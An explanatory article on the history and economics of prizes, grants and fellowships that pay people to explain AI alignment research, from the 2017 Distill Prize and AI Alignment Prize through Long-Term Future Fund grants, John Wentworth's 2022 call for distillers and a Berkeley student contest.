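# Prizes, fellowships and grants for explaining AI alignment research

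## What distillation is and three ways to pay for it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Researchers in the field use "distillation" to mean writing that makes existing research easier to understand, by explaining it, restructuring it or bringing scattered pieces of it together. This is unrelated to knowledge distillation, the machine-learning technique of training one model on another model's outputs. Since 2017, a handful of small funders and student groups have offered prizes, fellowships and grants for distilling alignment research. It is unusual for research funders to pay for this kind of work.

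Distillation is close to teaching, and the Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page, a reference entry on a discussion site for alignment researchers, covers the two together. In the comments under *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, a May 2022 post on the discussion site LessWrong, the post's author points out that a teacher can answer questions and change course when a student looks lost, whereas a written explanation has to be clear without that help. This makes it harder to produce, but it also lets one person's understanding reach any number of readers without anyone training more teachers. The name is a little misleading, since distilling a liquid concentrates it, while a good explanation of a dense two-page proof may run to ten pages. Someone who mainly writes such explanations is called a distiller.

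### Research debt

Much of the case for paying distillers goes back to *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay in Distill, an online journal that Chris Olah founded. Olah and Carter compare learning a research field to climbing a mountain that each generation makes taller. They regard much of the climb as waste, though researchers tend to see it as a rite of passage. Newcomers must spend this extra effort because people publish ideas and never go back to explain them properly. Olah and Carter call it research debt, by analogy with the technical debt programmers build up when they write code that is quick now and troublesome later.

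The essay divides the debt into four forms, which the Alignment Forum page reproduces. The first is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation. The second is undigested ideas, which are still rough because nobody has found the right analogies or language for them. The third is bad abstractions and notation, since a field often keeps the first formalism it developed. The fourth is noise, where there are so many papers that a reader must struggle to get a single sentence of content from each. Olah and Carter think experts suffer mostly from noise.

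Olah and Carter consider a group of N researchers who all want to follow one another's work. Each spends effort *a* explaining their own ideas once and effort *b* understanding each other member's ideas, so each person's total effort grows roughly as *a* + *bN*. Putting more effort into explaining reduces *b*. If 30 researchers each need 10 hours to understand a colleague's work (the numbers are invented), every member spends 290 hours on the other 29. Better explanations that halved the 10 hours would save each member 145 hours. Without such explanations, Olah and Carter argue, people protect themselves by specialising, and the field fragments.

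The same expression gives the total time spent on a single explanation with N readers, which is the form that matters to a funder. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a clear account of a difficult paper takes 80 hours to write and saves each reader 5 hours. It breaks even at 80 ÷ 5 = 16 readers. With 100 readers, it saves 500 hours of reading for 80 hours of writing. If it saves each reader only one hour, it needs 80 readers to break even.

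The calculation depends on who counts as a reader. Someone who would never have opened the original paper saves no time by reading the explanation, though they may learn something. A mistake in an explanation can waste hours of its readers' time. The calculation also values everyone's hour equally, so it probably understates the case for distillation when a student writes for senior researchers. Audience size matters most. Olah and Carter mention that more than 100,000 people read an average post on Olah's blog, so saving each reader one second saves about 30 hours in total. An explanation of a specialised alignment result is unlikely to reach that many people, so it has to save each reader much more than a second.

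Although the sum is often positive, researchers have little incentive to write explanations unprompted, because the writer bears *a* and the readers get the savings. Olah and Carter consider two other reasons, that researchers like their work to look difficult and that they dislike explaining, but give little weight to either. In their experience, good researchers don't find it worthwhile to take time away from new results. People who do want to distil have no career path, few places to learn and few role models, because colleagues don't regard the work as a real research contribution. Olah had informal support for such work but calls it too unreliable to build a career on. Olah and Carter base all this on their own experience and allow that other fields may differ. Eight years later, *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) still found that the production of explanations had not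 kept pace with that of knowledge.

Money may not fix the problem. Olah and Carter themselves warn that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, so a field cannot hand the job to less skilled outsiders. *How to get people to produce more great exposition* objects to schemes that rely on encouragement and cash because they assume that capable explainers exist and lack only a reason to start. The post argues that almost nobody can reliably produce good explanations, and that no course teaches the skill the way an undergraduate mathematics course teaches proof-writing. On this view, money alone would bring in many mediocre explanations. The post favors studying exposition as a science, with payment and mentorship in support.

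John Wentworth, the alignment researcher whose *Call For Distillers* of April 2022 helped prompt the post, broadly agreed with it in the comments. But he added that paying can still work if a funder can pick out the few people who are good, which should be easier than in most fields because anyone can read their writing. The main trap he saw was the illusion of transparency, where readers wrongly believe they have understood. The remedy is to have readers apply their new understanding to something.

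### Who bears the risk

If Wentworth is right, when and how the funder chooses matters a great deal. Funders can award a prize after seeing the work, but they have to choose whom to give a grant beforehand. Economists call prizes pull funding and grants push funding. *Push or pull?* (2015), a working paper from Lancaster University, describes grants as subsidising research input and prizes as rewarding output.

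A prize (or contest) pays for finished work, and the money goes to the entries that judges like best. *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026), by Challenge Works, an organisation that promotes prizes, says that the funder pays only for success and need not estimate what the work will cost or how anyone should do it. The entrants take the risk instead. If 40 people each spend 25 hours on an entry and ten of them win $500 each, the funder pays $5,000 and receives 1,000 hours of work. The winners earn $20 an hour, and the other thirty work 750 hours in total for nothing. An entrant with an average chance can expect $125 for 25 hours.

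Those odds affect who enters. People with a salary or a student stipend can afford to lose, and people who had already drafted the piece lose nothing by submitting it. The second case raises the question of what would have happened without the money. In *Consider paying for literature or book reviews*, Panickssery adds two risks of open bounties. Another writer may publish something better at about the same time, or a fussy sponsor may refuse to pay. The second risk is smaller when the sponsor posts many bounties and so has a reputation to protect. A funder can also reduce the competition by paying every entry above a set standard, as LessWrong did in a September 2021 pilot that offered $500 for each high-quality book review. The pilot drew 36 submissions and accepted at least nine.

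To run a prize, a funder mainly needs judges, and good ones are scarce. A judge of distillation has to know the original research well enough to catch errors and also notice where a newcomer would get stuck, which is hard for an expert. One commenter on the LessWrong post about exposition describes texts that every specialist admires and that beginners fail to understand. A panel of specialists could easily give such a text first place.

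A grant is money paid in advance to one applicant for a project that the applicant proposed. The funder bears the risk that the text is poor or never gets written. The grantee can pay the rent while writing, and so can take on a piece too long for anyone to attempt on the chance of a prize. The usual worry is that the funder cannot see how hard the grantee works and pays the same amount regardless, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Push or pull?* tests whether grants give weaker incentives for that reason. In distillation, the effort the funder cannot see would include checking one's understanding against the source, or watching a test reader misunderstand a passage and rewriting it.

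Azoulay and Li (2020), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, judge grants likely to be the best way to support early, exploratory science, where nobody can specify the result beforehand. Distillation fits that description only partly. The source material exists and a funder can name the paper that needs explaining, which is an argument for a prize, but it is much harder to predict whether a particular writer will find an explanation that readers understand. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, find incentive problems at several stages of the grant process, beginning with the selection of applications. Selection is perhaps easier than usual with distillers, since the grant-maker can read their earlier explanations. The grant-maker also has to check afterwards whether the text appeared and was any good, which a small funder can easily skip because it has already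 paid out the money.

A sponsor and a writer can also share the risk. Panickssery offered to write the review if at least ten people sent him $20 each. If fewer did, he would pay each of them back $25, so each sponsor would gain $5 and he would lose at most $45.

A fellowship pays a fixed-term stipend to a selected group working within one programme. The funder pays for the fellows' time and has some say over how they use it. The *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, for example, offered up to five writers three months of paid work on a single question-and-answer site, alongside one another and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. As with a grant, the funder pays whether or not the texts are good, but an editor can spot a weak draft early and help improve it. Fellows have a secure income during the programme but may not find a job in distillation when it ends. Fellowships also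 take the most work to run. Staff have to choose the fellows, assign topics, edit drafts and keep the group busy for months, and if they cut back on editing, the programme becomes little different from a set of grants.

### The forums and the Long-Term Future Fund

Most of these schemes were announced on three linked sites, which also host much of their output. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI, the Alignment Forum carries more technical posts by alignment researchers, and the EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Authors often post the same text on more than one of them. Readers vote posts up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. It is only a rough sign that people read a post, because scores vary with the site and its membership. *Call For Distillers*, for example, at one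 point had a karma of 56 on the Alignment Forum and 70 on the EA Forum.

Individual explainers looking for a grant had one obvious place to apply, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It was a donor-financed fund within EA Funds, a grant-making body in the same movement. According to *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything*, a question session from December 2020, it concentrated on global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics, and five volunteers recommended its grants. Between 2017 and 2026, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $42,000. It accepted applications at any time, including from people with no introduction.

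The fund closed in 2026, and *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the notice of its closure, is unusually frank about the burden of making small grants. Some of the managers' favourite grants were legally complex, as grants to individuals often were, and these took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the fund's parent charity. The fund deliberately relied on part-time managers because it believed that people doing the work judge it best, but this presumably left them few hours to follow up on old grants. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and promises quarterly public reports on what it funds and why. It expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and a few large successes to make up for the rest. That reasoning suits new organisations, which can grow, but it is less clear that it suits a single explanatory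 article, unless the article is very widely read.

### Four outcomes

What counts as a success depends on what the funder wanted, and money for distillation can bring about four different things.

The simplest outcome is that somebody produced a text. Anyone can check this by following a link, which is one reason funders and organisers tend to report it. A second outcome is that people read the text. The usual evidence is karma or view counts, but both are weak, since a person can vote for a post after reading one paragraph and a view may last ten seconds. A third outcome, and the hardest to observe, is that the text changed someone's work: a researcher understood a result sooner, dropped a bad idea, or built something on the explanation. The research-debt argument depends on this third outcome, because saving readers time matters only if they then do something with it.

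The fourth outcome is that the work trains the writer or draws them into the field, which can happen even if nobody reads it. Another commenter on the LessWrong post about exposition said that most distillation he had seen there, including much of his own, was useful as a learning exercise and "completely useless for most other people". A funder who wanted new researchers might be quite satisfied with that result, though one who wanted explanations would call it a failure.

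The fourth outcome also changes the earlier calculation. If the writer would have spent 50 of the 80 hours studying the paper anyway, the explanation took only 30 extra hours, and six readers are enough to make up for that time. Similarly, a student keen enough to enter a contest on alignment research might have joined the field without one.

Funders learn different things depending on how they pay. Contest judges see the text but seldom the writer, fellowship organisers see whether the writer improves from week to week, and grant-makers see an application and perhaps a final report. To learn whether a text changed anyone's work, any of them would have to ask its readers some months later, and none of the three includes that step unless the funder adds it.

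## 2017 to April 2022: the first prizes and the call for distillers

### The Distill Prize

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the launch of their journal, *Distill*, on Google's research blog on 20 March, along with the Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning, which rewarded good explanations. The prize covered machine learning as a whole, with no special place for alignment.

According to Distill's page on the prize, its $125,000 endowment came from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, the AI company DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 and agreed to administer the prize. In its grant note, *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, it describes the money as a way to get more of this kind of work done and lists the grant under its programme on transformative AI. DeepMind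 (2017), announcing its own sponsorship, praised those who take the time to make obscure results understandable.

The organisers expected to give $10,000 prizes every year from 2018 for work finished before 1 January of that year. The number of prizes would depend on how much outstanding work they found, and they hoped to decide by the end of each February. Anyone could nominate a writer by email, but not themselves. The work could have appeared in any venue, as OpenAI's *Distill* pointed out, and the prize was legally separate from the journal. The endowment would have paid for twelve prizes, enough to last until 2029 at one a year or until 2021 at three a year.

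The organisers probably never made an award. As of September 2026, the prize's page listed no winner and still described the 2018 awards as upcoming, and no announcement of an award is easy to find elsewhere. At least one admirer nominated the teacher of an online course and a blogger who wrote about language processing. The committee may have paid somebody quietly, but that would be odd for a prize meant to give public recognition. The journal went on hiatus in 2021, but the prize was a separate legal entity and did not have to end with it. The page has no information on what happened to the $125,000.

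Even if the Distill Prize had worked, it would have left most of the problem unsolved. Olah and Carter had argued that people who explain research lack a career path, and an unexpected $10,000 for finished work does not provide one. Because nobody could apply, nobody could plan around the money, though nobody would have lost weeks of unpaid work to a failed entry either. A prize like this works mostly by changing what a field admires, which requires people to hear who won.

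### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017 two LessWrong writers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, offered $5,000 for work that advanced the understanding of AI alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, put up the money and had the final say on the winners. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) required entries to appear online for the first time between 3 November and 31 December and to "contain novel ideas about AI alignment", so a clear account of somebody else's result did not qualify. One entrant submitted an essay comparing alignment to parenting, because the entrant thought the usual metaphors, such as the AI that makes paperclips, fail to convince the wider world that the problem is hard. The entrant wondered whether the essay was too "soft". The organisers thanked the writer, but the essay did not win.

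The organisers did care how well people wrote. They offered feedback on early entries and told one entrant that the easiest way to improve the post was to add a simple real-world example to each section. After the deadline they sent participants comments and published a summary of their most common advice, so entrants got some of the editing that a fellowship would provide.

Their choice of winners shows the same taste. The first prize of $5,000 went to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment, for *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Goodhart's law is, roughly, that a measure becomes unreliable once somebody optimises for it, and Garrabrant sorted the ways this can happen. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement*, granted that the law was already widely known but found the new way of breaking it down very valuable. In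 the next round, the top prize went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a long paper on the sources of misalignment in reinforcement learners, AI systems that learn from rewards. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) praised it for "tying together a lot of previous work on the subject". In mid-2018, Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 for a research agenda that Mowshowitz and Slepnev called much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic. Good exposition helped all of these authors win, but they also had something new to say, and work that only explained existing ideas was not eligible.

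The prize ran for four rounds and paid out $60,000 in total.

| Round | Entry period | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | under $375 |
| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | from 12 participants | 2 | $10,000 | $833 per participant |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

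The organisers raised the first prize pool from $5,000 to $15,000 after seeing the entries. The last round drew only ten entries, although the average entrant could expect to win more than five times as much as in the first round and had longer to write. One of that round's two top prizes went to Abram Demski and Garrabrant for *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts. Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize in *Announcement* because participation had slowed from round to round.

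They did not give a cause. One possibility is that the first round drew on half-finished drafts, while later rounds had to wait for new ones. Another is that amateurs were discouraged. Before the first deadline, a commenter had asked what chance an outsider would have if professionals entered, and four of the first six winners worked at MIRI or at the Foundational Research Institute, another research nonprofit. In the second round, only one of the five prizes went to somebody without an affiliation. A contest for explanations might discourage amateurs less, since newcomers have some advantage in knowing what confuses other newcomers, but it would need new entrants just as much.

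Comments on the prize also give unusually direct evidence of its effects. Garrabrant said that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had sat in his drafts folder for months, about 20 percent written, and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize. He said that writing it got him started on writing in public and led to his later posts. Another commenter had begun to put effort into alignment because of the prize but thought the money was not the reason, and guessed that the prize showed amateurs that serious researchers wanted to hear from them. These accounts come from people who had just won or who liked the prize enough to comment on it, so they show that such effects happen but not how often.

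Everitt and Hutter's paper was the opposite case. A commenter objected that a 67-page paper must have been under way long before the contest, and that rewarding it did nothing to stimulate new work. Somebody who described the unspent prize money as their own, evidently Christiano, replied that he wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and that withholding a prize from a researcher who would have done the work anyway would only mean that he kept the money. He also thought that a rule against such work would push every winner to pretend that the prize had made the difference. Other commenters agreed that rewarding only work that the prize had prompted would be ideal, but saw no way to do it without odd side effects.

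Christiano's answer is good for a funder who wants to support researchers in general. It is weaker for a funder who has $5,000 and wants a particular paper explained, because then it matters a great deal whether someone would have written the explanation without the money.

### Early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

Before 2022, the clearest case of a funder paying someone to explain alignment was the Long-Term Future Fund's support for Robert Miles's YouTube videos. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) report lists $39,000 for him to produce videos on AI alignment, out of $875,150 distributed in that round. Its *September 2020* (2020) report lists another $60,000 for videos and for communication and media support to AI safety organisations. Fund manager Oliver Habryka's write-up of the 2020 grant started from the fund's earlier support for Miles, and the repeat grant at least suggests that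 the managers liked the earlier work. The two grants total $99,000, more than the AI Alignment Prize paid to all its winners, and went to one person who was already good at explaining alignment.

Miles mainly addresses the public. The fund managers' reasoning about explanations for researchers is easiest to see in a grant that was nominally for research. In 2021 Adam Shimi received $60,000 for a year of independent alignment work after a PhD in the theory of distributed computing. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, the manager Adam Gleave singled out Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness, the question of what it means for a system to pursue goals. He called it an excellent introduction and a good example of "research distillation", and said that both universities and the big corporate AI labs give people too little incentive to write this kind of work.

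Gleave was less sure that the field needed many of them. He wrote that AI safety was still fairly small and doubted that it needed much distillation yet, though he thought a little more would help and that the need would grow with the field. The research-debt argument is weaker in a small field, because an explanation saves time only for the people who read it. Elsewhere in the same report, when discussing top-up grants to PhD students, Gleave gave rough prices for an extra hour of a junior safety researcher's time. He would be very excited to pay $50, would weakly favour paying $100 and would lean against $200. At $100 an hour, a $60,000 grant has to save other researchers 600 hours. If an explanation saves each reader five hours, it needs 120 readers who would otherwise have worked through the originals, which was a lot for a small field in 2021. The comparison is harsh on Shimi, who planned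 to spend much of his year formalising goal-directedness, but it shows why a fund manager who admired distillation might still hesitate to fund a full year of it.

The rest of Gleave's case was about Shimi as a researcher. Shimi had finished a PhD, and Evan Hubinger of MIRI was mentoring him for about an hour a week, which reduced the usual risk of independent research. Gleave also counted the literature review as evidence of Shimi's ability. Shimi was interested in distillation for its own sake, and in November 2020 he had asked LessWrong readers for examples of great distillers, which drew 12 comments.

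The fund's next report contains 18 grants, none of them labelled as explanation. The closest is $80,000 to Alex Flint, an independent researcher who proposed to find the assumptions that people in alignment use without noticing and make them explicit. In Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (July 2021), Habryka praised Flint's ability to clarify badly specified problems and reduce them to something more essential. He admitted that Flint sometimes lost something important in doing so, but thought that even this was often useful because it helped to show where the important part was. A reader who relied on the simplified version instead of the original would not get that benefit.

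From that report on, grantees could choose whether the fund wrote publicly about them, so there may have been more grants for explanation than the reports list. One grant, mentioned only in a 2022 comment, paid somebody to translate AI safety texts into Russian.

### The call for distillers

John Wentworth, who would give the job its name, had received $35,000 from the fund in the same round as Shimi. The grant was to develop tools for testing the "natural abstraction hypothesis", which holds, roughly, that different minds looking at the same world will tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. Four of the six managers gave his application the highest possible score. On 4 April 2022 he posted *Call For Distillers*, which takes about three minutes to read. LessWrong's list *Distillation and pedagogy* at one point showed the post with 209 points and 44 comments, while a 2018 link to Olah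 and Carter's original essay had 28 points.

Wentworth began by saying that many technical alignment researchers are bad or mediocre at writing up their ideas so that other people can follow them, and that those who can do it still need a lot of time, which delays their results. In his own case, he had roughly worked out the mathematics showing that two definitions of abstraction are equivalent: information that many parts of a system repeat, and information that stays relevant far away. The post appeared about two months later because explaining the result decently took so much work. Even then, he did not think the explanation was all that good, and he still had no post that explained well why anybody should care.

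He wanted other people to specialise in working out the intuitive meaning of a researcher's mathematics and why it is interesting, rather than asking researchers to write better. He sketched two ways to make a living from this work.

An independent distiller picks research that others have published and explains it. Wentworth expected such a person to supply the motivation and intended applications, invent new examples, reduce the argument to its key intuitive story and show how that story fits the applications. He thought few people could invent new examples or find the core of a mass of mathematics, which would limit the number of independent distillers. He named Miles as an existing one, though Miles aims at a more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind. People in the field had still found Miles's videos useful.

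An adjunct distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly writes up what they are thinking and why. This saves the researchers time and lets outsiders see work in progress. Wentworth also expected it to speed up the research, since a good example can help someone who is still trying to prove something. The difficulty is finding someone to work with. His example of an adjunct distiller was Mark Xu, who had written up some of Hubinger's and Christiano's thinking, with the aim, Wentworth believed, of doing technical research later. Wentworth thought this was a good strategy and expected it to be common. He also expected people who stayed in distillation long term to become better at it.

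His list of scarce skills covers both jobs. A distiller must be able to come up with intuitive examples unaided, while reading a proof or in the middle of a mathematical conversation, and to extract the central story from the argument. They must write or draw well enough to convey the intuition to a wider audience. They should also do most of the work of understanding the researcher and making the ideas clear to the reader, so that neither has to spend hours explaining or decoding. An adjunct must also write decent things quickly and often, without too much perfectionism, and an independent distiller must be able to work mostly alone.

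The role is hard to fill because somebody who can invent a new example for an unfamiliar theorem has most of the skills needed for research, and research brings more recognition. Wentworth did not say what would persuade such a person to stay in the role.

He advised people who wanted to work independently to choose some research and distil it. He reasoned that anybody can see whether an explanation is good, so a beginner should soon have a few pieces to show in a grant application, and he suggested applying to the Long-Term Future Fund or the FTX Future Fund. (The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, closed when the exchange collapsed that November.) He warned that a beginner might need practice before producing anything very good. Like a contest, this plan starts with unpaid work, but the writer can show the same samples to several funders.

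He advised would-be adjuncts to just ask researchers, which he thought people did too rarely and which worked surprisingly well, and to make clear what they would add. To prove themselves beforehand, they could distil the researcher's published work, or interview the researcher about one part of it and write that up. The interview would also let the two find out whether they got on.

Commenters pointed to one such job that already existed. Demski, Kosoy and a writer known as Diffractor had recently advertised for somebody to help explain infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and choose well when the world is more complicated than any hypothesis it can hold in mind. The theory works with whole sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. One commenter, who thought it might matter for their own work, had "bounced off" the posts that set it out and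 took the advertisement as a sign that many others had too. Demski and Kosoy had both won money in the AI Alignment Prize. Kosoy had won partly for presenting an earlier agenda accessibly, but still sought an explainer for infra-Bayesianism.

### Objections in the thread

Several readers disputed that distillation is a separate activity. One wrote that researchers also read things, get confused and slowly become less confused, and that the main difference is whether they write down how it happened. Someone explaining a paper may also find a mistake in it, which is original research. The same commenter had started in the field by spending a few months writing unoriginal explanations, and thought it was a great way to learn. Another reader suspected that the idea came from treating alignment like mathematics, where a theorem holds even if it is badly written up. Much conceptual work in alignment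 is more like a long argument across blogs, talks and papers, with rejoinders and retractions, so it is hard to say where explaining stops and contributing starts.

A mathematician in the thread worried, more practically, that if a field hires distillers, its authors may decide that clarity is somebody else's job. This commenter worked in two areas of geometry, one that expects authors to explain themselves and one that tolerates poor and incomplete explanations, and doubted that anyone should lower the demands on researchers. The commenter conceded that low standards sometimes let people publish faster.

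One reader who responded believed that a fairly large group of people want to become alignment researchers but would not be good enough to do it very effectively, and that many of them might do more good as distillers or teachers. This is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's list of skills, since someone who has them all is not obviously a weaker researcher. But a person may be excellent at explaining a known argument and have no idea what to prove next.

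The objection applies less to adjunct distillers than to independent ones. One commenter could not understand how anybody does mathematics without already having examples and an intuitive story in mind. If that is right, the researcher already has the story and an adjunct can ask for it, while an independent distiller has to reconstruct it from the paper and may end up with a different one.

Many people disliked the word because it suggests concentrating, and they proposed replacements. One reader wanted "pedagogy". Another preferred "explainer", finding "pedagogy" too broad because it includes questions such as how long a lecture should run before a break. A third, who was looking for distillers and would pay them, proposed "dilution & blending". This commenter could often state an idea in a few sentences, but they left the reader too large a leap. Another reader asked why alignment needed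 its own term when "writing", "teaching" and "explaining" were available. The disagreement has some practical importance for a funder, because applicants who think the job is to compress will send in summaries, which a researcher who can state the idea in a few sentences already has.

The longest objection was about plagiarism. The commenter had rewritten a chapter of the *Handbook of the Biology of Aging* in livelier language, with more examples and a slightly different structure, crediting the original author for both the ideas and the structure. When the commenter described the project on a forum for academics, the replies were hostile, calling it theft and saying that anyone who considered it was unfit to be a graduate student. The commenter concluded that a literature review is safe because it weaves many sources into something new, while a retelling of one source looks like copying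 even with full citation. Academics have no settled custom for such retellings. The commenter advised asking the original author first and thinking seriously about keeping the piece private.

A reply argued that trouble was much less likely, because one sentence at the top crediting and linking to the original work would satisfy nearly everybody, and academics generally like it when people try to understand them. The commenter on the other side acknowledged that the first version of the forum post spoke of "publishing" the chapter, which many took to mean passing it off in a journal. That weakens the story considerably, although the commenter reported that the hostility continued after the correction. The danger seems small within alignment, since Wentworth and the infra-Bayesians were asking people to retell their work. It is more serious for a student who hopes to apply for academic jobs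 with a portfolio of retellings.

Others accepted the case for distillers but asked how they would earn a living. One comment suggested that an organisation create a salaried post, which would provide the mentorship, connections, motivation and job security that someone relying on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund or the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund would lack. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, was hiring research assistants and fellows at the time, and an employee said their duties would include some distillation. A salary addresses Olah and Carter's complaint about the lack of a career path more directly than a prize or grant does, but a distiller in a general research post would probably spend most of the week on other work. Readers also proposed hiring people who already had the skill, and one on the EA Forum suggested looking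 for technical writers who had worked on complicated software.

### Bounties, matching funds and overhead

Readers also discussed how to pay distillers. One proposed that a sponsor publish a list of papers and promise payment for any Alignment Forum post about one of them that reached 10 karma, with larger payments at 25 and 50. The sponsor would not need judges, because votes would determine quality, and writers would know the terms in advance.

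Votes are a flawed measure of how well a post explains a paper. To reach the top step, an explanation of one technical paper would have needed to be nearly as popular on the Alignment Forum as *Call For Distillers* itself. Two good explanations of the same paper might split the readers between them and both fall short. The voters there are also mostly specialists, as likely as expert judges to overlook what beginners need. Karma may be a poor guide to insight too. In Garrabrant's thread on the first AI Alignment Prize, a repeat entrant listed four posts in order of karma and noticed that this was exactly the reverse of the order in which the entrant valued their insights.

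Another reader suggested quadratic funding, a way of sharing out a pool of matching money that Gitcoin, a platform for funding open-source software, had made familiar. A grant-maker sets up the pool and individual researchers pledge what an explanation of each paper would be worth to them. If the pledges for one paper are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on up to *c*ₙ, the bounty for it is

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

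and the pool pays the difference between this and the sum of the pledges. Suppose that 16 researchers each pledge $25. They have pledged $400 between them, the formula gives (16 × 5)² = $6,400, and the pool adds $6,000. If one researcher pledges the whole $400 alone, the formula gives (20)² = $400 and the pool adds nothing. In practice the pool runs out and the sponsor has to scale every match down in proportion. The scheme favours papers that many people want explained a little over those that one person wants explained a lot.

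That is the right preference for distillation, because the work is worth the effort only if enough people read it. Pledging also gets researchers to say beforehand which papers they are struggling with, which prize committees and grant-makers are unlikely to know. However, a group of friends who pledge together, or one person with several accounts, can draw a large match for very little money, and the sponsor would have to watch for that in a small community where most people know each other. The formula also sets only the size of the bounty, so somebody still has to decide whether the explanation is correct and clear enough to earn it. The commenter would have contributed to such a fund, and would have been more likely to write distillations if it existed.

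Thomas Kwa asked Wentworth which of his own posts he most wanted distilled. Wentworth listed them in order of priority and, guessing what Kwa would ask next, said he would not create bounties for them because he did not want to deal with the overhead. He added that other people were well qualified to set up bounties, since the audience for distillations of his work was everyone except him.

He was half right. Readers are the best judges of whether an explanation is clear, but a bounty that leaves out the original author, who is the best judge of whether it is true, will sometimes reward a clear explanation that is wrong. The overhead also includes writing the terms, reading submissions, turning down those that fall short, and paying for those that succeed. Wentworth wanted distillers to save him time, but running a bounty of a few hundred dollars might well have taken more of his time than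 it saved. He later conceded, in the comments on *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, that the post had been worth writing because it took him little effort, though he did not think it had addressed the main bottleneck.

One commenter in the thread suggested a test that would need almost no money. The distiller would sit beside someone from the intended audience, or join them on a video call, ask them to think aloud while reading the draft, and note where they get stuck. Software designers routinely test their products this way. A funder could make the test a condition of any grant or prize, and an hour of it would show the distiller problems that a karma score would not.

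On the EA Forum, a reader who had studied chemistry for three years and was new to AI was "incredibly excited" by the post. The reader wanted to start at once but did not know which research was worth distilling or what a great distillation looked like, and soon reported that Jonas Hallgren had shared a document, the *Distillation Alignment Practicum*, that answered both questions.

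## 2022: a student contest in explaining alignment research

On 13 April 2022, nine days after Wentworth asked for distillers, EA UC Berkeley, the effective altruism club at the University of California, Berkeley, opened its AI Safety Distillation Contest for university students. The top prize was $2,500 and the deadline was 20 May. Aris Richardson organised the contest with help from Akash Wasil, who also chose the recommended readings. In the EA Forum announcement, *Calling for Student Submissions*, Richardson wrote that the argument that alignment needs more distillers had inspired the contest.

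The contest also had purposes beyond distillation. Richardson thought that university students had few tangible ways to engage with AI safety and was planning a series of contests, of which this was the second. The series would let students find out whether alignment work suited them, give the good ones something to show for it, and become a name that computer science students recognised. The first aim listed for the distillation contest was to recruit computer science students who had never heard of alignment or effective altruism, the second was to involve interested students more deeply, and the third was "potentially producing useful distillations".

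### Rules and readings

University students in any country could enter, as long as they wrote in English. Richardson first considered judging graduate students more strictly or giving them a separate tier. In the end master's and PhD students could enter too, but Richardson tried not to say so directly in the advertising, to avoid intimidating undergraduates. Richardson turned down independent researchers and people who had finished their degrees when they asked to take part, because the contest was meant to build university groups. That makes sense for recruitment, but it excluded some of the people best placed to write a good explanation.

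Entrants had to pick a post or paper that would benefit from a clearer explanation, state which parts they would distil, and explain those parts with a new example or application. If the source dealt with an unsolved problem, they could also propose a solution. Inventing a new example is demanding, and Wentworth had named it as a skill that few people have.

The reading list included technical papers from an introductory alignment curriculum and Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, a series of posts on why very capable AI might be dangerous. It also included several of Wentworth's posts and Evan Hubinger's series on learned optimisation, which is about AI systems that come to pursue objectives of their own during training. Entrants could choose something else, at the risk that the judges would not find it confusing enough to need distilling. Readers suggested additions, including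 infra-Bayesianism. One commenter suggested papers by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and said that both the commenter and Hendrycks would love somebody to distil them.

One prospective entrant, deciding what to explain, asked whether anyone had tried hard to understand a particular post and failed, and whether that person would read a draft to check that the explanation was clear. This would have been an easy way to find out which texts needed explaining, and it would have given each entrant a test reader. Richardson also wanted to hear the answers, but did not require entrants to take either step.

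Richardson advised entrants to write for readers "a few levels lower" than the original's audience. If the original was for alignment researchers, that might mean computer science students or, better but harder, people who had never heard of alignment. Richardson at first accepted only PDFs. A commenter who was planning better support for distillations on LessWrong objected that far fewer people read a text if they have to click through to it. Others pointed out that some of the best explanations are interactive web pages. Richardson then changed the form to accept links.

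### Criteria and the question of a bar

EA UC Berkeley announced six criteria: depth of understanding, clarity of presentation, rigour, concision, originality of insight and accessibility. Judges might also prefer entries that drew on several sources or could serve as an introduction to a topic. Richardson's later description of the rubric leaves out rigour and adds two looser measures. Under "X-Factor", a judge could give an entry any number of extra points for a quality the other criteria missed, such as a particularly good application, though most entries were to get none. For the "Subjective Rating", the judge ignored the rubric and rated the entry from 1 to 10.

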